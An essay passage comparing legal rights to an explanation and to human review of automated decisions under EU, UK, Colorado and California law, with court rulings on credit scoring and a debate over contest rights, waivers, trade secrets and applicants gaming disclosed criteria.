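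For years the word "solely" left a gap in the EU's protection against automated decisions. In Germany, banks use credit scores calculated by a company called SCHUFA. When a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the decision was the bank's. The bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise neither company would have to explain the score to her.

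A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what the answer must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every step would not.

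That is a counterfactual explanation, and as Huang and Grote pointed out, it may leave out the fact that is wrong. The court's ruling on trade secrets is stronger. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or judge, who weighs both sides' interests, and national law can't favor secrecy in every case.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people who are significantly harmed by a decision based on a "high-risk" AI system ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include software for judging creditworthiness, hiring staff and deciding on public benefits. The right applies whether or not a human took part, so it covers decisions where an official signs off on the software's recommendation. But it does not entitle anyone to have a human make the decision, and it does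 not apply where other EU law already grants the same explanation.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation. The new date for systems of this kind is 2 December 2027. The European Commission drafted the delay to cover the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. A lawyer could therefore argue that the right already exists, but it would cover few decisions until the definition applies.

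Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The older, tighter conditions still apply to sensitive information such as health records, so they would cover a decision like Hale's.

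The Act did improve one definition. A decision now counts as solely automated when there was no *meaningful* human involvement, which makes it harder to get round the law by having an official spend four minutes on a case and click "approve".

### Colorado's two attempts

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on the subject, Senate Bill 24-205, which required companies to take care that high-risk AI systems did not discriminate, even unintentionally. On 9 April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing, among other things, that it was vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The federal government moved to join the suit two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law made companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups and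 between the sexes, yet exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The company and the government were objecting to a law about discrimination, and neither mainly objected to a duty to explain decisions. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The law never took effect. On 14 May, while xAI's suit was still pending, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

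The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), concentrates on procedure. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, though older discrimination laws still apply. It covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. The software need not decide alone, as long as its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result.

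The organisation must announce beforehand that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to send them a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it, and to tell them how to exercise their rights. They can then ask for wrong facts to be corrected, although not scores or predictions, and for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and access to the main evidence and the principal factors behind the output, and must not simply default to that output. This defines human review better than any of the seven policies that Green found calling for "meaningful" human input.

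The statute does not expressly say that the person must receive reasons, but draft rules would add that requirement. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, would require the principal reasons "with specificity" and would reject references to internal standards, much as federal credit law does. If the reason was a score, the person would learn the score and the data behind it. The draft also goes further than any American court has. An organisation would break the law if it could not accurately explain why the software had influenced the decision, so in the fields the statute covers, nobody could lawfully rely on a model they could not explain.

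The draft would also bar the reviewer from using such software, protect the reviewer from pressure by senior managers, and require reasons specific to the person's evidence. Where possible, the decision would not take effect until the review was finished. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable. If a shop denied someone a credit card, the reviewer could simply confirm that the software had worked as designed and that the applicant's credit score was too low.

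Several of these provisions may not be in the final rules. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and must adopt final rules before the new year. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the October draft still went beyond the statute. The same objection could fairly be made to the duty to give reasons in the August text, because a description of a decision is not obviously the same as the grounds for it.

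The law's exemptions matter more than its drafting. Insurers that follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying. The main duties apply to health insurers and most health-care providers only as employers, so the law would not have helped a Colorado patient in Gene Lokken's position. The law covers decisions about public benefits, but it binds a "person doing business in Colorado", and a state welfare department might argue that it does not fit that description.

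Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before he takes action. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the law for its exemptions and for not letting people sue companies that violate their rights.

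California's rules begin on the same day and apply only to larger businesses. They cover software that replaces human decision-making, so they don't apply when a person understands the output, considers the other evidence and can change the result (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*). When the rules do apply, the business must generally let people either opt out of the software or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

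| Law | Who is bound | What triggers it | What they must explain | Must a human act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Lenders | Refusing credit, by any method | The specific principal reasons | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Companies and public bodies | A significant decision by software alone, or a score that a lender draws strongly on | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Yes, on request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
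| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Users of high-risk AI systems | A harmful decision based on the system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| UK law since February 2026 | Companies and public bodies | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes, on request |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Those doing business in the state, with large exemptions | An adverse decision that software materially influenced | The decision and the software's role; the principal reasons, if the draft rules survive | Yes, on request, if commercially reasonable |

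### A right to contest, and whether people can sign it away

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should give people a general right to contest significant AI decisions, by private companies as well as by government. American proposals at the time mostly concentrated on what organisations should do in advance, such as testing and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban support those measures, but argue that people also need a way to challenge decisions in their own cases, for the same reasons that support due process, such as correcting mistakes and showing respect.

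They add that "a right to contest" could mean several things. A legislature can prescribe detailed steps, with forms and deadlines, or set a general standard and let organisations work out the rest. It can also provide only a procedure, or combine the procedure with a substantive right, so that someone who wins the argument is entitled to a particular result. Article 22 of the GDPR sets a general standard with few substantive rights. By contrast, when an American cardholder disputes a charge, a statute sets the deadlines and limits what she can owe. On this analysis, Colorado's legislature chose a general standard, and the state's attorney general has been trying to write the detailed steps.

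I think the substantive half matters most to the person who loses. Hale can defeat a state agency because the law entitles her to an aide if her score is 50. If she proves to the bank that it has her address history wrong, she has shown only that it made a poor business decision, and it may still refuse her.

Frank Pasquale argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that nobody should be able to contract out of a fair hearing before a human. Otherwise, a company could use its standard terms to remove even a well-drafted right. American companies already use such terms to replace lawsuits with private arbitration, which the Supreme Court has generally allowed. An employer or lender could add a clause accepting the software's decision as final, and applicants who needed the job or loan would sign it.

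The Supreme Court has accepted some waivers and rejected others even where the Constitution applies. In 1972 it let a company give up notice and a hearing because the company's lawyers had negotiated the clause and it had received something in return. The same year, in *Fuentes v. Shevin*, it found no waiver in the fine print of the contract under which Margarita Fuentes had bought a stove on credit. Those cases suggest a narrower limit on waivers than Pasquale's. A construction firm that prefers a quick AI arbitrator to a slow human one loses nothing that the law needs to protect, and someone who already knows what the dispute is about might sensibly choose speed. But a job applicant who ticks a box doesn't know what the software will decide or why. Barring waivers made before a dispute begins would address most of Pasquale's concern.

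### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Businesses object first to the expense. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs, and he asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. That request is reasonable, since companies need time to redesign their letters. But lenders have explained refusals to millions of people a year for half a century without giving up on credit scoring. Human review costs more because it needs a person each time. Colorado's test of what is commercially reasonable makes sense for a store card but less sense for a tenant losing her home, which is why the draft rules shift the burden to the company.

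**Trade secrets.** A company that publishes its model may lose it to competitors, but few of these laws require publication. The principal reasons for one refusal reveal very little, and a competitor could learn as much by applying for a loan. The harder cases arise when the person needs to test the model itself. Colorado lets the company withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it is doing so, but she then learns only that something was withheld. The European court's solution, in which a judge or regulator sees the material first, is better for her. Judge Winmill did something similar with Idaho's test booklet.

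One objection to disclosing criteria is that people will game them. How serious this is depends on the criteria. If a lender discloses that it penalises late payments, applicants will try to pay on time, which is what the lender wants. If its model penalises people who apply from an old phone, they will borrow a newer one, and the factor will stop predicting anything. Gaming is therefore a problem mainly for factors that only correlate with the behaviour the company cares about, which are also the factors refused applicants have the best reason to resent. Fraud detection is the strongest exception, because a thief who learns which pattern gave him away will avoid it. Colorado's statute exempts fraud prevention altogether. This exemption is too broad, because it gives no help to people whom software wrongly marks as frauds, as happened to thousands of people in Michigan.

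### Compared with the constitutional standard

These statutes reach further than the Constitution. They bind private companies and don't require a protected interest, so a first-time applicant with no claim to the loan or the job still learns why she was rejected. The GDPR and Colorado's law let her obtain the data about her and have errors corrected. Some of the statutes entitle her to a human reviewer, which no American court has required of a government agency that uses software. If Colorado adopts its draft as filed, it will also prohibit unexplained models outright in the fields the draft covers, whereas a court applying the *Mathews* test would first weigh the value of an explanation.

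These statutes require less than due process does on timing. Due process normally entitles someone with a protected interest to know the grounds before she loses it, so that she can respond. Under the statutes, a refused borrower may wait 30 days for an explanation of a decision already made, as may a Coloradan who has lost a subsidy. Colorado's draft would pause the decision during a review, but only "where possible" and only after the person affected has asked for one. The statutes also do not guarantee a hearing or a decision-maker with no stake in the result, and the Colorado reviewer may be an employee of the company that made the decision.

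Statutory rights are also easier to lose. Colorado repealed its first law before anyone could use it, the EU has postponed its newest right, and Britain has rewritten the one it inherited. A legislature can't repeal, postpone or rewrite due process, although it can abolish the benefit that due process protects. Constitutional claimants can also go to court themselves, as Nicholas Bessey has done, while a Coloradan with a complaint must rely on the attorney general, who has two-fifths of an employee for the work.
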